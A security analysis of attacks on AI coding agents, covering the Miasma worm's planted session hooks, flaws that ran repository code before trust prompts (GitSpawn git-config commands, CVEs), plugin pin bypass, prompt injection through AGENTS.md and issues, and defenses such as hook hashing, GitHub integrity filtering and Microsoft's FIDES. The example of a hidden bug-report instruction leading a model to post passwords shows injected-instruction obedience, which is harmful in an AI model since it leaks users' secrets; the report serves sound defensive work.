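Miasma could spread much faster than an AutoRun worm, which depended on someone carrying a drive to another computer. Miasma changed five repositories in 49 seconds from a machine the victim had never used. It still reached far fewer places than Conficker did. But a developer's computer can be worth more to a criminal than an ordinary one, because its tokens may give access to an employer's cloud accounts or let the worm publish packages that thousands of companies install.

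Defenders also had an advantage they lacked with USB drives, because most of the infected repositories were on one website, whose owner could take them offline. But copies that people had already downloaded stayed on their disks with the launchers inside.

Microsoft left AutoRun on for CDs in 2011 partly because a worm can't write to a read-only disc. A project can get some of the same protection by requiring a second person to approve every change to its main branch, as Kurmi recommends. A stolen token then isn't enough to add a launcher there, unless its owner can waive the rule. The payload that Florescu examined checked for such restrictions before choosing a branch, so protecting only the main branch would leave the others open.

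### Why a label for outside files would have missed it

The fake recruiters sent applicants a stranger's project, whereas Miasma put its launchers into projects that people already worked on, using accounts that already had permission to change them. The typical victim Fogel describes downloads an internal repository that a teammate updated last week and clicks Trust without much thought. The victim is right about who owns the repository but doesn't know that someone has stolen the teammate's token.

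A Mark of the Web for coding agents might have marked mantine-datatable for a stranger downloading it for the first time, but it would not have done so for Florescu and his regular contributors, or marked Azure/durabletask for the Microsoft staff who maintain it. Office has the same weakness with attachments sent between colleagues, which is how Melissa spread.

Recording the author of each change would not have been enough either. The worm forged names and dates, and the account behind the durabletask commit belonged to a real contributor. A missing digital signature was a better clue, but Florescu's ordinary commits were also unsigned, so the malicious ones didn't stand out. The payload also included a method for making commits that GitHub would display as verified, and the same malware family published malicious packages with valid build attestations.

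A default that applies regardless of origin would have worked better against the hooks and the task. The AutoRun update applied to every USB drive, including one borrowed from a colleague. Likewise, an agent that never ran a repository's commands automatically would have stopped Miasma's session hooks, but many teams use such hooks for security checks and would need another way to start those checks.

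### Cleaning up, and what changed

GitHub's response was uneven. It suspended Florescu's account on June 4, apparently because its systems had detected the strange commits, but left the payload in his repositories. He had reported the attack himself but could no longer remove the files. He got the account back on June 8, after publishing his story. By then Microsoft's repositories had been offline for almost three days.

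Other owners were slower to clean up. For *Most repos hit by the Shai-Hulud worm are still infected*, Florescu checked the repositories on a public list nearly a week after the attack and found the live payload in most of them. Some owners had deleted the files in a new commit, which leaves them in the project's history, or had cleaned one branch and missed another. Florescu suspects that some were opening the infected folder in an editor to fix it, which could run the payload again. He asked people not to mass-report the repositories, because GitHub had responded to his one report with an automatic takedown, and the owners were victims too. His concern is fair, but a repository left online can infect someone else. A warning page that blocked downloads but still let the owner in would have been better for both owners and other users.

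Canceling the stolen token first, as is usually advised, could cause more damage on an infected computer. StepSecurity found that Hades installs a background program that checks the GitHub token every minute for up to 72 hours and deletes the user's files if the token stops working. Socura had warned of a similar danger on June 3 in the May and early June package attacks. Fogel advises disconnecting the computer from the network and removing the background program before canceling the token. In instructions dated June 5, Kurmi tells victims to replace all their credentials but doesn't mention this danger.

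That month, Microsoft changed VS Code to open new folders in Restricted Mode. Developers had been asking for something like this since at least January, so the worm may not have been the reason. The change does little to protect folders that a developer had already trusted, which is where a colleague's infected commit would arrive.

The attackers made the worm easier to copy. On June 8, they used hijacked accounts to publish its toolkit in repositories named Miasma-Open-Source-Release, according to Fogel. Toulas mentions a StepSecurity report of a related attack on gpt-pilot, an AI programming tool with more than 33,700 stars on GitHub. It is unclear whether another wave as large as the one in June spread through agent hooks before December.

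## Approval checks for hooks and settings, and where they failed, 2025 to 2026

Miasma put its hooks into repositories that developers had already trusted, so Claude Code did not prompt for approval again. Codex would prompt, because it ties approval to each hook's content. Companies can go further and allow only hooks that an administrator supplies. In 2025 and 2026, however, researchers found several ways for a project to run code without a hook, in some cases before the developer had answered any prompt.

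### Three designs for approving hooks

The table shows what happens when a colleague's commit adds a hook to a project that the developer already trusts.

| Design | Where it is in use | What the developer approves | What happens to the new hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the folder | Claude Code, by default | The whole project, once | It runs |
| Separate approval | Codex, by default | The project, then each hook | Codex skips it until the developer approves it |
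| Administrator's hooks only | Claude Code and Codex, as an option | Nothing | It never runs |

A single prompt requires the least work and lets a team add a useful check to its repository without every member having to approve it, but it also lets a worm with a stolen token add a hook the same way.

Administrators can allow only the company's own hooks, which suits companies that use hooks as security controls. In Claude Code, this option blocks hooks from users, projects and most plugins, but not from plugins the administrator has forced on, according to PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml*. Codex has a similar option, and users can't switch off the administrator's hooks from its hook menu.

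These controls need someone to maintain them. OpenAI leaves companies to install the hook scripts on each computer and keep them up to date. Settings installed on a developer's computer don't apply to sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, so Anthropic tells companies that use those sessions to deliver the settings through Anthropic's servers as well. An open-source maintainer like Florescu has no administrator to do this work, just as home users had nobody to turn on Office's macro policy in 2016.

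The option also covers only hooks. PromptArmor lists separate controls for tool servers and permission rules, so an administrator who sets only this option leaves those two unrestricted.

### How Codex ties approval to a hook's content

Codex asks about the project first and the hooks second:

1. The developer opens a project and decides whether to trust it. If the answer is no, Codex loads none of the project's hooks, though it still loads the developer's own.
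2. If the answer is yes, Codex lists every hook it finds, including any from plugins. It computes a hash of each hook's definition, the entry in a settings file that gives the event and the command to run.
3. Codex compares each hash with the ones it saved when the developer approved hooks in the past.
4. A hook with a matching hash can run. Codex skips any hook that is new or has changed, and warns the developer at startup.
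5. The developer reads the definition and either trusts the hook or disables it. If the developer trusts it, Codex saves the new hash.

According to Datadog Security Labs, OpenAI stopped untrusted projects from loading hooks in version 0.122.0, introduced the hashes in 0.129.0, and added a full review screen at startup in 0.131.0.

Suppose someone steals a teammate's token and uses it to add a session-start hook to a shared project. When a developer downloads the change and starts Codex, the project is still trusted, but the hook doesn't run because it has no saved hash. Codex asks the developer to review the hook, which nobody on the team has mentioned. That request is a much better clue that something is wrong than a general question about the folder.

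### What the hash leaves out

Most hooks name a script instead of containing the whole program. In the main example in OpenAI's documentation, five of the six hooks run a script stored in the repository. Datadog points out that the hash doesn't cover that script. After a developer approves a hook that runs a code-style checker, an attacker with access to the repository can replace the checker without changing the hook. The hash still matches, so Codex runs the new script without requiring new approval.

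Codex could hash the script too, but the hash wouldn't cover anything the script downloads, as in 0DIN's demonstration. Each bug fix to the script would also require a new review. It may be simpler to keep the scripts outside the repository, where a malicious commit can't change them. OpenAI recommends roughly this for administrators' hooks.

Codex saves its approvals as hashes in the user's own configuration file, where other programs can write them. Sidekick, a tool that protects unsaved work in the text editor Neovim, calculates the hash for its own hook and saves it there, so users don't have to review the hook (docs.rs, *sidekick 0.7.0*). Malware already running with the user's permissions could presumably do the same, so the hashes protect against a changed repository but not against an infected computer.

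The check can also block hooks that users want to run. Aident AI's *Codex Desktop Project Hooks Not Running* describes a session-start hook that the desktop version of Codex silently skipped, although the user had trusted the project. The hook ran after the user approved it in the terminal version and restarted the desktop app. It also ran with an option that OpenAI provides for bypassing the review in automated jobs whose hooks are vetted elsewhere. Aident AI warns against leaving that option on, but users are probably tempted to do so when a hook stops working for no visible reason.

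Skipping a hook can be unsafe, because the hook may be what blocks destructive commands. According to Anthropic (2026), an option added to Claude Code in October 2026 can block an action if the hook that was supposed to check it can't start or takes too long.

### Code that ran before the prompt appeared

A trust prompt helps only if the project's code can't run until the user accepts it. In 2025, Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536) that let a project's code run before the user had accepted the prompt.

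Another flaw from that year affected people who used Claude Code with newer versions of Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. When Claude Code checked Yarn's version number, Yarn first loaded the project's plugins, so a malicious plugin could run before the user had agreed to anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59828* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Claude Code 1.0.39 as the fixed version.

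Cursor's command-line agent had a similar problem in 2026. A cloned repository could run a command before the agent asked about trust, and the command ran outside the sandbox even if the user had turned it on. The security company Manifold Security reported this on July 20. Cursor fixed the part of the flaw that let commands run before the trust question within three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*. It then closed the report as "informative", meaning it saw no security impact, though the quick fix suggests that somebody at Cursor thought the flaw mattered. Cursor published no advisory, so people on older versions got no notice that they should update.

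### Other settings that worked like hooks

Datadog's researchers tried to run code from a trusted project without declaring a hook. In Codex they used a tool server, which started as soon as the project opened. In Claude Code they used environment variables, which are values that a program passes to the programs it starts. A project's settings can define these variables, and some affect which program runs. The researchers used one to make Claude Code start a program from the repository instead of Git.

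In both tests the developer had already trusted the project, so neither test bypassed the trust prompt. But a developer who searched the repository for hooks before trusting the project would have found none, and Codex's review of hook definitions never ran.

Datadog concluded that a list of forbidden variables would always be incomplete, since any program can decide what its own variables do. Anthropic has been extending its lists anyway. Its changelog for September to November 2026 includes these restrictions on what project settings can do:

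- They can't send usage records to an address of the project's choosing.
- They can't weaken a sandbox that an administrator requires.
- They can't connect Claude Code to the user's Chrome browser.
- They can't turn one of Auto mode's checks back on after the user has switched it off elsewhere.

On November 9, Anthropic also changed how Claude Code finds Git and other programs on Windows so that it skips some of the unsafe locations. This looks like a partial response to Datadog's test, though the entry covers only Windows and doesn't mention Datadog.

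In a related change in June 2026, Claude Code began asking before it writes several kinds of file that can run code later, including shell startup files and the configuration of some build tools, according to Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026). It asks even if the user has told it to accept edits automatically.

These changes are sensible, but each one blocks only a danger that somebody has already noticed. With default deny, Claude Code would instead ignore every environment variable in a project's settings except those on a short approved list. That would break some projects, because teams define their own variables, such as the address of a test database. Anthropic would have to make Claude Code ask about those variables or let users approve them by name.

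### A pin that nobody checked

A plugin bundles skills, hooks and tool servers so that people can install them together. A marketplace can review one version of a plugin and pin it by recording its commit hash, a fingerprint that Git computes from the project's content and history. Everyone who installs the plugin should then get the reviewed version.

On September 17, 2026, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) showed that pinning a plugin to a specific version could fail in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. All four requested the pinned version from Git but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could give different code a misleading name, and the agent would install it while the pin still looked correct. With automatic updates on, the user didn't have to click anything.

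Taking control of a plugin's repository is a plausible attack. In earlier research, AIR Security reported the hijacking of 925 skills through their repositories, which affected 134,000 agents. Pinning was supposed to protect people against this. Those who relied on pinning had followed expert advice, as had those who relied on the Windows setting that didn't fully turn AutoRun off.

Marketplaces couldn't fully fix the flaw, because the agent turns the pin into code on the disk. AIR Security considered having marketplaces accept only plugins from sites that reject misleading names, which in practice means GitHub. That would exclude other sites the agents officially support, and it wouldn't help with the form of the attack that affected Gemini CLI. AIR Security sells its own marketplace, so it has an interest in making the public ones look weak, but two of the vendors did fix the flaw.

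Anthropic fixed the problem in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. According to Sakis, Copilot still had no fix on September 21, and Gemini CLI would not get one because Google had discontinued it.

Codex's hook review should have limited the damage even before the fix, since it also applies to hooks from plugins. But a swapped plugin could contain a malicious skill or tool server instead. Red Hat (2026) also warns of plugins whose updates have no version pin or hash, so anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever is in the repository at the time.

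### GitSpawn

On September 1, 2026, Manifold Security publicly reported eight flaws in seven coding agents under the name GitSpawn. Claude Code had two, and Codex, Cursor, goose, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build had one each.

Some Git settings contain a command, such as one that speeds up finding changed files in a large project. Git reads these settings from the repository's own configuration and runs the command when another program checks the repository's status. Coding agents check the status in the background, usually at startup, to learn the current branch and which files have changed. An attacker could therefore put a command in the configuration, and Git would run it when an agent checked the status.

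The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the command in the Git config ran with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. Claude Code and Hermes Agent ran it before the user had accepted the trust prompt. Qwen Code ran it before the user had logged in, and Grok Build ran it at the first keystroke. In goose, it ran when the user started a code review, before goose had contacted a model.

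Cloning a malicious repository didn't trigger any of this, because a clone leaves out the original's local configuration. A copy sent by ZIP archive, shared drive, synced folder or USB stick can include it. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) points out that web agencies often receive old client sites as folders, because the client never had a repository address to give them. These client folders were therefore riskier for the agencies than cloned repositories, even those from strangers.

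Digital Matters goes too far in calling a clone from any source safe, because that is true only of GitSpawn. Miasma's hooks arrived through ordinary clones and updates. Cursor's August flaw needed only a clone, as did a separate Claude Code flaw that Anthropic fixed in June.

The table combines Manifold's retest on September 1 with later changes.

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
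| Codex | Fixed in 0.131.0 of the terminal version, and in the desktop apps |
| Cursor | Fixed, apparently without an advisory |
| Claude Code, at startup | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review | Open in 2.1.252 on September 1, apparently closed in October |
| Qwen Code | Open in 0.22.3 on September 1 |
| Grok Build | Open in 1.0.13 on September 1 |
| Hermes Agent | Open in 0.21.0 on September 1 |

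It isn't clear whether the makers of the last three have fixed them since.

The Codex fix came in the same version that completed the hook review. In versions 0.129.0 and 0.130.0, Codex ran a hook only after the user had approved its exact definition, but it would run a command from the repository's Git configuration without asking.

*Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) counts five reports that vendors closed as duplicates because other people had already found the flaws. One was for Grok Build. Its maker, xAI, had classed an earlier report as "informative" and left the flaw unfixed. Alibaba accepted the report about Qwen Code but hadn't fixed the flaw by September. Manifold contacted the makers of Hermes Agent six times, but they never assessed the report about Hermes Agent.

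### Waiting for trust or removing the settings

Microsoft dealt with the same weakness in VS Code in 2021 by not running Git until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic made a similar change in November 2025, when Claude Code stopped checking the repository's status before the user accepted the trust prompt. But version 2.1.193, from June 2026, again ran Git before the user accepted the prompt.

According to paddo, Anthropic then switched to leaving the early Git commands in place and overriding the dangerous settings in each one. Any new feature that runs Git needs the same overrides, but Manifold found that the cloud review feature still applied another setting, which the company hasn't named. OpenAI had the same difficulty with Codex and issued three advisories for three different settings.

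grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* takes a kinder view of Anthropic. It inspected Claude Code versions from 2.1.263 on, found the text of the overrides in the program, and concluded that Claude Code applies them to every Git command. But that text shows only that the overrides exist. It doesn't show that each command uses them. paddo tested the startup route in version 2.1.259 with a harmless script, and the script didn't run.

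VS Code's rule seems the better first defense because it also covers dangerous settings that nobody has thought of. It is also easier to test, since a developer can check whether Git starts before anyone clicks Trust. But the rule stops helping once the user clicks Trust. The web agency that receives a client's old site will almost certainly trust it, and then the next status check can run the command. Overriding the settings still protects the agency at that point, so a coding agent needs both defenses.

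Claude Code's cloud review now seems to have both. According to two changelog entries from October, it checks for trust before it runs Git. However, neither entry mentions GitSpawn, and scripts can still turn the check off.

Since October 2022, Git has had an optional setting that covers only a repository hidden inside another one, though commentators often recommend it as a defense against this kind of attack. When grith tried the setting on a folder with a harmless test command in its configuration, the command still ran. Git's developers regard settings that run commands as features, and in 2022 they had no plans to change them.

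### Is trust the user's decision?

When researchers report that a project can run code, vendors often reply that users should open only projects they trust. There is a good case for this, because someone who asks an agent to run a project's tests has agreed to run the project's code, and another prompt about hooks won't make that code safe. Datadog more or less agrees when it compares trusting a project to running its setup script.

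The argument doesn't work for GitSpawn or the other flaws that took effect before the approval prompt appeared, because the user hadn't yet made a decision. Such a flaw means the vendor's own safeguard is broken, so xAI and Cursor had little reason to classify the reports they received as "informative".

Even a user who gets to decide may not have enough information to do so. Datadog calls the choice hard, if not impossible, because a reviewer has to check every place where an attacker could hide something. It provides a search for common danger spots but warns that an empty result doesn't prove a project is safe.

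Approval can also become outdated, as it did with Miasma. An agent that saves one approval for the whole folder also applies it to code added later.

Leaving approval to users seems fair if the agent runs nothing before they decide, tells them what will run, and asks again when that changes. No agent discussed here did all three for every kind of executable setting.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

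Datadog advises opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that contains no sensitive credentials, such as a temporary virtual machine that the developer deletes afterwards. Unlike an approval prompt, this doesn't depend on anyone spotting the attack.

Suppose the mapping library from the start of this report contains a launcher that every check misses. On the developer's usual computer, the launcher could steal a GitHub token, cloud passwords and anything else in the home folder. In a virtual machine without those files and credentials, it still runs but finds little to steal. A worm like Miasma also can't spread from there, because it needs a token to write to the next repository.

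The isolation has to surround the agent and everything it starts. The agent's own sandbox isn't enough, because it normally confines the commands that the model asks for, and GitSpawn's command started from the agent's own background call to Git. grith sells a tool that monitors all of these programs from the operating system, and tested it on a GitSpawn-style attack that targeted a decoy key. The tool blocked two of the four suspicious operations and held the other two for a person to decide. The result is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself, on only one agent.

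Isolation is harder for everyday work, because an agent with no credentials can't do much. It needs a login for its model, and many teams also want it to push code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* advises security teams to check whether their agents have a developer's full credentials or a more limited account. A short-lived token for a single repository would let the agent push its changes while giving a thief much less access. Developers could also keep the token outside the environment, review the changes and push them themselves.

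If the isolated environment shares its project folder with the main computer, malicious code inside it can add a hook or change the Git configuration, and a tool on the main computer may later run that hook or a command set in the configuration. Developers can avoid this by copying out only the source changes they have reviewed, though this takes more effort than sharing the folder.

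## Tracking where instructions came from, 2026

An agent that has to push code needs some credentials, so isolation can't remove all the risk. It would also help if the agent treated a stranger's instructions more cautiously than a colleague's, but to do that it needs a record of where they came from. GitHub and Microsoft have both built labels for the text that agents read, and some code review tools load instructions only from files the project has already accepted.

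### What a label would have to record

The Mark of the Web was useful to Office because many of a clerk's workbooks never came from the internet. But nearly every repository comes from the internet, including a developer's own project after a fresh clone, so the same mark would end up on almost everything.

Microsoft's labels for coding agents are hardly more precise. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, GitHub's tool server can now label files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. An attacker can't change these labels by rewording the text. But the scheme gives Florescu's own instruction files the same label as a stranger's, and it would trust an internal repository that a worm had used a teammate's token to infect.

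A more useful label would record who wrote the text, whether someone else reviewed it, whether the project merged it and whether it has changed since. Git supplies only part of this. The author's name on a commit is whatever the committer entered, so Miasma could forge it. GitHub records which account pushed a commit and who approved a pull request (a proposed change to a project), but a clone doesn't include the approvals, so an agent on a developer's computer would have to fetch them from GitHub.

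### GitHub's integrity levels

GitHub Agentic Workflows are automated jobs in which an agent sorts bug reports, reviews code or updates documentation. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, describes a filter that gives each item one of five levels:

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests, and commits on the project's default branch |
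| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from anonymous users and people with no history on the project |
| Blocked | Content from accounts the project has blocked |

Whoever sets up the job chooses the lowest level the agent may see. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for an agent that refactors code and "unapproved" for one that sorts issues, since it has to read what the public writes. The filter removes anything below the chosen level before the model sees it, however harmless the wording looks. This is an improvement on scanners that search for suspicious phrases.

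Maintainers can raise an item to "approved" by labeling it or, if the project allows it, by giving it a thumbs-up. A disapproving reaction overrides the approval, and blocking the author overrides everything. Reactions are convenient but risky because people also use a thumbs-up to agree with a feature request, so a maintainer who likes the idea could let through an instruction hidden further down. GitHub Next doesn't say whether editing an item cancels its approval. If approval survives edits, an outsider could get a harmless issue approved and then change it, which content-bound approval would prevent.

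The top level is also less strict than it sounds, because any commit on the default branch counts as merged, even one pushed directly without review.

The filter covers what an agent fetches through GitHub's tool server and command-line tool. An agent that loads AGENTS.md from a local copy of the repository apparently bypasses the filter, so it protects better against hostile issues and comments than against hostile instruction files.

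These levels depend on a person's standing with the project's maintainers. That makes sense for jobs the maintainers run themselves, but it wouldn't help an applicant who clones a fake recruiter's project. The recruiter owns the repository, so everything in it would count as merged.

### How FIDES blocks actions

Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) lets the model read untrusted text but restricts what the agent can do afterwards. It labels each piece of content by whether it is trusted and how confidential it is. When content with different labels is combined, the stricter labels apply to all of it.

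Microsoft explains the system using the example of an agent that sorts issues on a public project. In the example, someone has hidden a request for the project's passwords in a bug report.

1. The agent fetches the report. FIDES labels it untrusted and public, and the whole session becomes untrusted.
2. The hidden text fools the model, which opens a file of passwords. FIDES allows this, but the file is private, so the session is now private too.
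3. The model tries to post the passwords as a public comment. The comment tool accepts only public content, so FIDES blocks the call or asks the user.
4. If the hidden text had told the model to overwrite a file instead, FIDES would have stopped that as well, because the writing tool doesn't accept calls from an untrusted session.

The leak fails even though the model did what the attacker wanted, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

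This is harder to apply to a coding agent. If the agent loads an untrusted AGENTS.md at the start, the session is untrusted before the developer types anything, and the rule in step 4 would block every edit. Microsoft's narrower policy for Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal agent, stops the agent from posting publicly when the session contains both untrusted text and private data. It doesn't interrupt work that involves only public repositories. This protects private data, but a malicious instruction could still make the agent add harmful code to a public project.

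FIDES could also trust text that it shouldn't. It treats unlabeled tool output as untrusted, but other unlabeled content as trusted, on the assumption that the developer wrote it. If a programmer builds an agent that copies AGENTS.md into its built-in instructions and forgets to label the file, FIDES would trust a stranger's text as much as the developer's.

Both versions are experimental. The version for Microsoft's Agent Framework works only in Python, and the Copilot CLI version covers only selected GitHub tools and no other tool servers. Microsoft says its earlier research showed that labels can reduce the need for human approval. But neither its descriptions of these products nor GitHub Next's post reports how many attacks the labels stopped or how often they interrupted legitimate work. The rules are predictable, but their protection depends on how well people label the data and restrict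 the tools.

### Which branch review tools read

In a pull request, the base branch is the project's existing version, and the head branch contains the proposed changes. If a review agent loads its instructions from the head branch, whoever proposed the changes can also write instructions for the agent.

Qwen's *Code Review* documentation says Qwen Code's review command reads a project's review rules from the base branch for this reason. GitHub's Copilot used to do the same but switched to the head branch on July 17, 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026). The switch covers AGENTS.md, Copilot's own instruction files and skills. GitHub wanted teams to be able to test new instructions before merging them.

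In the same release, GitHub put Copilot's reviews behind a firewall by default, except on customers' own machines, where the firewall doesn't work yet. The firewall makes stealing data harder, but it can't stop an instruction to overlook a bug. That matters most in projects that have configured Copilot to approve changes, because an outsider can write some of the instructions for a reviewer whose approval may count. By default, Copilot's reviews don't count toward the required approvals.

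Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs the agent on pull requests. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail* describes a flaw in versions before 1.0.74. Those versions started any tool server that a pull request defined, so an attacker could run code and steal the project's keys. The action now first restores the project's settings and tool-server definitions from the base branch.

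The action also restores CLAUDE.md, but at first only the copy in the top folder. On April 29, the GitHub user mahangu (2026) proposed in *fix* to cover copies in subfolders too, and the proposal was still open on May 18. The proposal's list of protected files doesn't include AGENTS.md, which newer versions of Claude Code read when a project has no CLAUDE.md. Anthropic may have added it since, so a project that relies on AGENTS.md should check the current list.

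| Review tool | Where its instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Copilot code review | Head branch |
| Qwen Code's review command | Base branch |
| Claude Code GitHub Action | Base branch, for the files on its list |
| Claude Code base action, a simpler component | Whichever branch the project's workflow has checked out |
| Anthropic's hosted Code Review | Not stated |

Anthropic warns that the base action doesn't restore any settings. The missing answer for the hosted service matters because, according to Anthropic's *Code Review*, every agent in a review treats REVIEW.md as its highest-priority instructions. However, the service's findings don't approve or block a change on their own.

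Even with instructions loaded from the base branch, the reviewer still has to read a proposed AGENTS.md to judge it, and the model might follow it anyway. But the model receives the proposed text as material to review rather than as guidance, so it can more easily recognize an instruction that doesn't belong there.

### The same edit by three routes

Suppose the mapping library is a public project, and its AGENTS.md explains how to run the tests. Someone adds a line that tells agents to run a setup script first, and the script steals tokens.

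**An outsider proposes the edit.** The outsider has never contributed, so GitHub's filter rates the pull request "unapproved" or "none", and an agent limited to approved content never receives it. Qwen Code reviews the change under the old AGENTS.md, while Copilot loads the new one. The Claude Code GitHub Action doesn't start by itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, only people with write access can trigger it by default, and GitHub withholds a public project's secrets from runs started from an outsider's fork. The hosted service also doesn't start until someone requests a review in a comment.

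**A maintainer merges the edit** without opening the script, since the line looks routine. The edit now has GitHub's highest level and is on the base branch, so every tool that reads AGENTS.md loads it as guidance. The labels are accurate because the project did accept the text, but everyone who relies on them inherits the maintainer's mistake.

**A thief pushes the edit with a maintainer's token.** If the project allows direct pushes, the edit immediately gets the highest level, even though only the thief has read it. GitHub Next acknowledges that its filter would also rate comments from a compromised maintainer's account as approved.

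| Protection | Outsider's pull request | After the merge | Pushed with a stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's filter, set to "merged" | Hidden from the agent | Visible | Visible |
| Review tool that reads the base branch | Doesn't load it as guidance | Loads it | Loads it |
| Review tool that reads the head branch | Loads it | Loads it | Loads it |
| Microsoft's label for public repositories | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |

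Only Microsoft's crude label is right every time, because it marks even the legitimate version of the file as untrusted. In a private repository, it would mark the thief's edit as trusted.

Requiring a second person's approval, as Kurmi recommends, would stop the third route if the token's owner can't waive the rule. It would also help with the second route by giving a colleague a chance to catch what a careless maintainer missed. The rule needs to cover the scripts that AGENTS.md mentions as well as the file itself, whereas Codex's hook hashes don't cover referenced scripts.

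### What signatures and attestations prove

A signature on a commit, like one on a macro, makes any later change detectable but doesn't show that the content is harmless. It can also expose a forged name if the project knows whose key to expect, but it doesn't show that the key's owner read the content or meant to sign it.

Miasma had a way to obtain GitHub's "verified" badge, and the badge proves even less to someone who doesn't check who signed. A project can make the badge harder to abuse by accepting only certain keys and keeping them on devices that require a touch for each signature. A thief with only a GitHub token then couldn't sign as the maintainer, but malware on the maintainer's computer could still alter something the maintainer was about to sign.

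A build attestation is a signed statement of which automated system built a package, and from which repository and commit. It helps when someone steals a publishing token and uploads a package built elsewhere, because that package won't have an attestation from the project's build system.

In 2026, attackers using the same malware family as Miasma published malicious packages with valid attestations. If an attacker gets malicious code into a project's real build, the build system will correctly certify that the package came from that build. Investigators can use the attestation to work out where to look, but someone still has to judge whether the code is safe.

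Attestations are of little use for a plain AGENTS.md, since no build system produces it. They could help with skills that people install as packages by showing that a skill came from the repository in its listing, though a skill from a hijacked repository would also pass that check.

### How a summary loses its label

When a language model summarizes or rewrites text, the label recording where the text came from can disappear, much as the Mark of the Web can when someone unpacks a ZIP file. The model's output is new text, and nothing connects it to the stranger who wrote the original unless the surrounding software copies the label.

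FIDES copies the label automatically. In its stricter mode, the main model never receives untrusted text. A separate model with no tools summarizes the text, and FIDES rightly labels the summary untrusted too, because it could still contain the attacker's instruction, reworded.

The drawback is that untrusted labels accumulate. Microsoft says that after one untrusted issue enters a session, the rest of the session is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the issue. The user may then have to approve so many actions that the approvals become routine. One way to avoid this is to limit the separate model to a fixed kind of answer, such as "bug" or "feature request". An attacker might still make it give the wrong answer but couldn't pass a command through it.

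GitHub's filter seems more likely to lose track of the original author. It rates content by the account that posted it, and its built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot. If Copilot summarizes an outsider's issue in a comment, the comment would apparently count as approved even though the issue didn't. A maintainer who pastes the outsider's text into a new comment would raise the text's level in the same way.

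Labels that record where text came from are easiest to lose when the text moves from a session to a file. *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, warns that an agent can change the rules files that guide later sessions. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page and then adds what it read there to AGENTS.md. The file has no label, and after a commit the developer appears as its author. The next session loads it as the developer's own guidance. Keeping the label would require Git, the editor and every agent to store and respect it, and Windows programs haven't managed that reliably even with the much simpler Mark of the Web. Until then, an agent could ask the developer before writing to any instruction file in a session that has read outside text.

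### What ignoring instruction files would cost

If labels can't show which instruction files are safe, a tool could ignore every unreviewed file. Four studies from 2026 help estimate what would be lost, but they compared having an instruction file with having none and didn't separate reviewed files from unreviewed ones.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Qwen Code, and Codex with two models. It used 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Codex repeat 124 small changes from ten projects. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on 17 tasks. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gave four agents the same 278-word rules file.

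| Study | Change in success with a file | Change in time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues, files by developers | Up 2.4%, not significant | Cost up 19% on average |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, files by models | Down slightly, not significant | Cost up 20% to 23% |
| Lulla and colleagues | Not tested | Median time down 29% |
| Khatri | None measurable | Little overall |
| Dhuri | Tests passed fell from 98.2% to 90.9% | About 3 cents more per task for Claude Code |

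The February version of the study by Gloaguen and colleagues has a more negative abstract, which says instruction files tend to reduce success and raise costs by over 20%. That fits the model-generated files, which lowered success in five of eight comparisons, but developer-written files helped slightly with every agent except Claude Code. The revised version calls neither effect statistically significant. The paper also says developer-written files raised costs by "at most 19%", but in its table that is the average, and the increase for Codex with GPT-5.2 was about 42%.

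Lulla and colleagues disagree about efficiency. Their agent finished sooner and produced 17% less output with an instruction file, although the median total amount of text it processed hardly changed. Khatri suggests the studies conflict partly because one used Codex and the other Claude, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too. The choice of tasks seems a more likely reason. Lulla and colleagues tested only changes of up to 100 lines and picked instruction files that described the project's structure and conventions. They also didn't test whether the finished code was correct.

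Khatri's study was too small to settle the matter. It had only a 57% chance of detecting a file's effect on the success rate, even if that effect was 30 percentage points. In Dhuri's study, nearly all the decline came from Codex, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents moved by less than 2.5 points. The file contained two rules that conflicted on these tasks, and Codex added a feature that the task didn't require. Dhuri ran each combination once, so another run might give a different figure.

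On this evidence, an agent that ignored developers' instruction files would fail about one more task in 40 at most, and it might cost less to run. The loss could be larger for a company with unusual internal tools, because these studies relied heavily on public Python projects, whose tools the models probably knew already.

Some lines in instruction files are useful. One project in Khatri's study warned agents that its full test suite took over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner, though this covers only a handful of tasks. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) cites research on skills in which most of the gains came from rules that named specific commands or file paths. However, an attacker would also most want to add lines that name commands.

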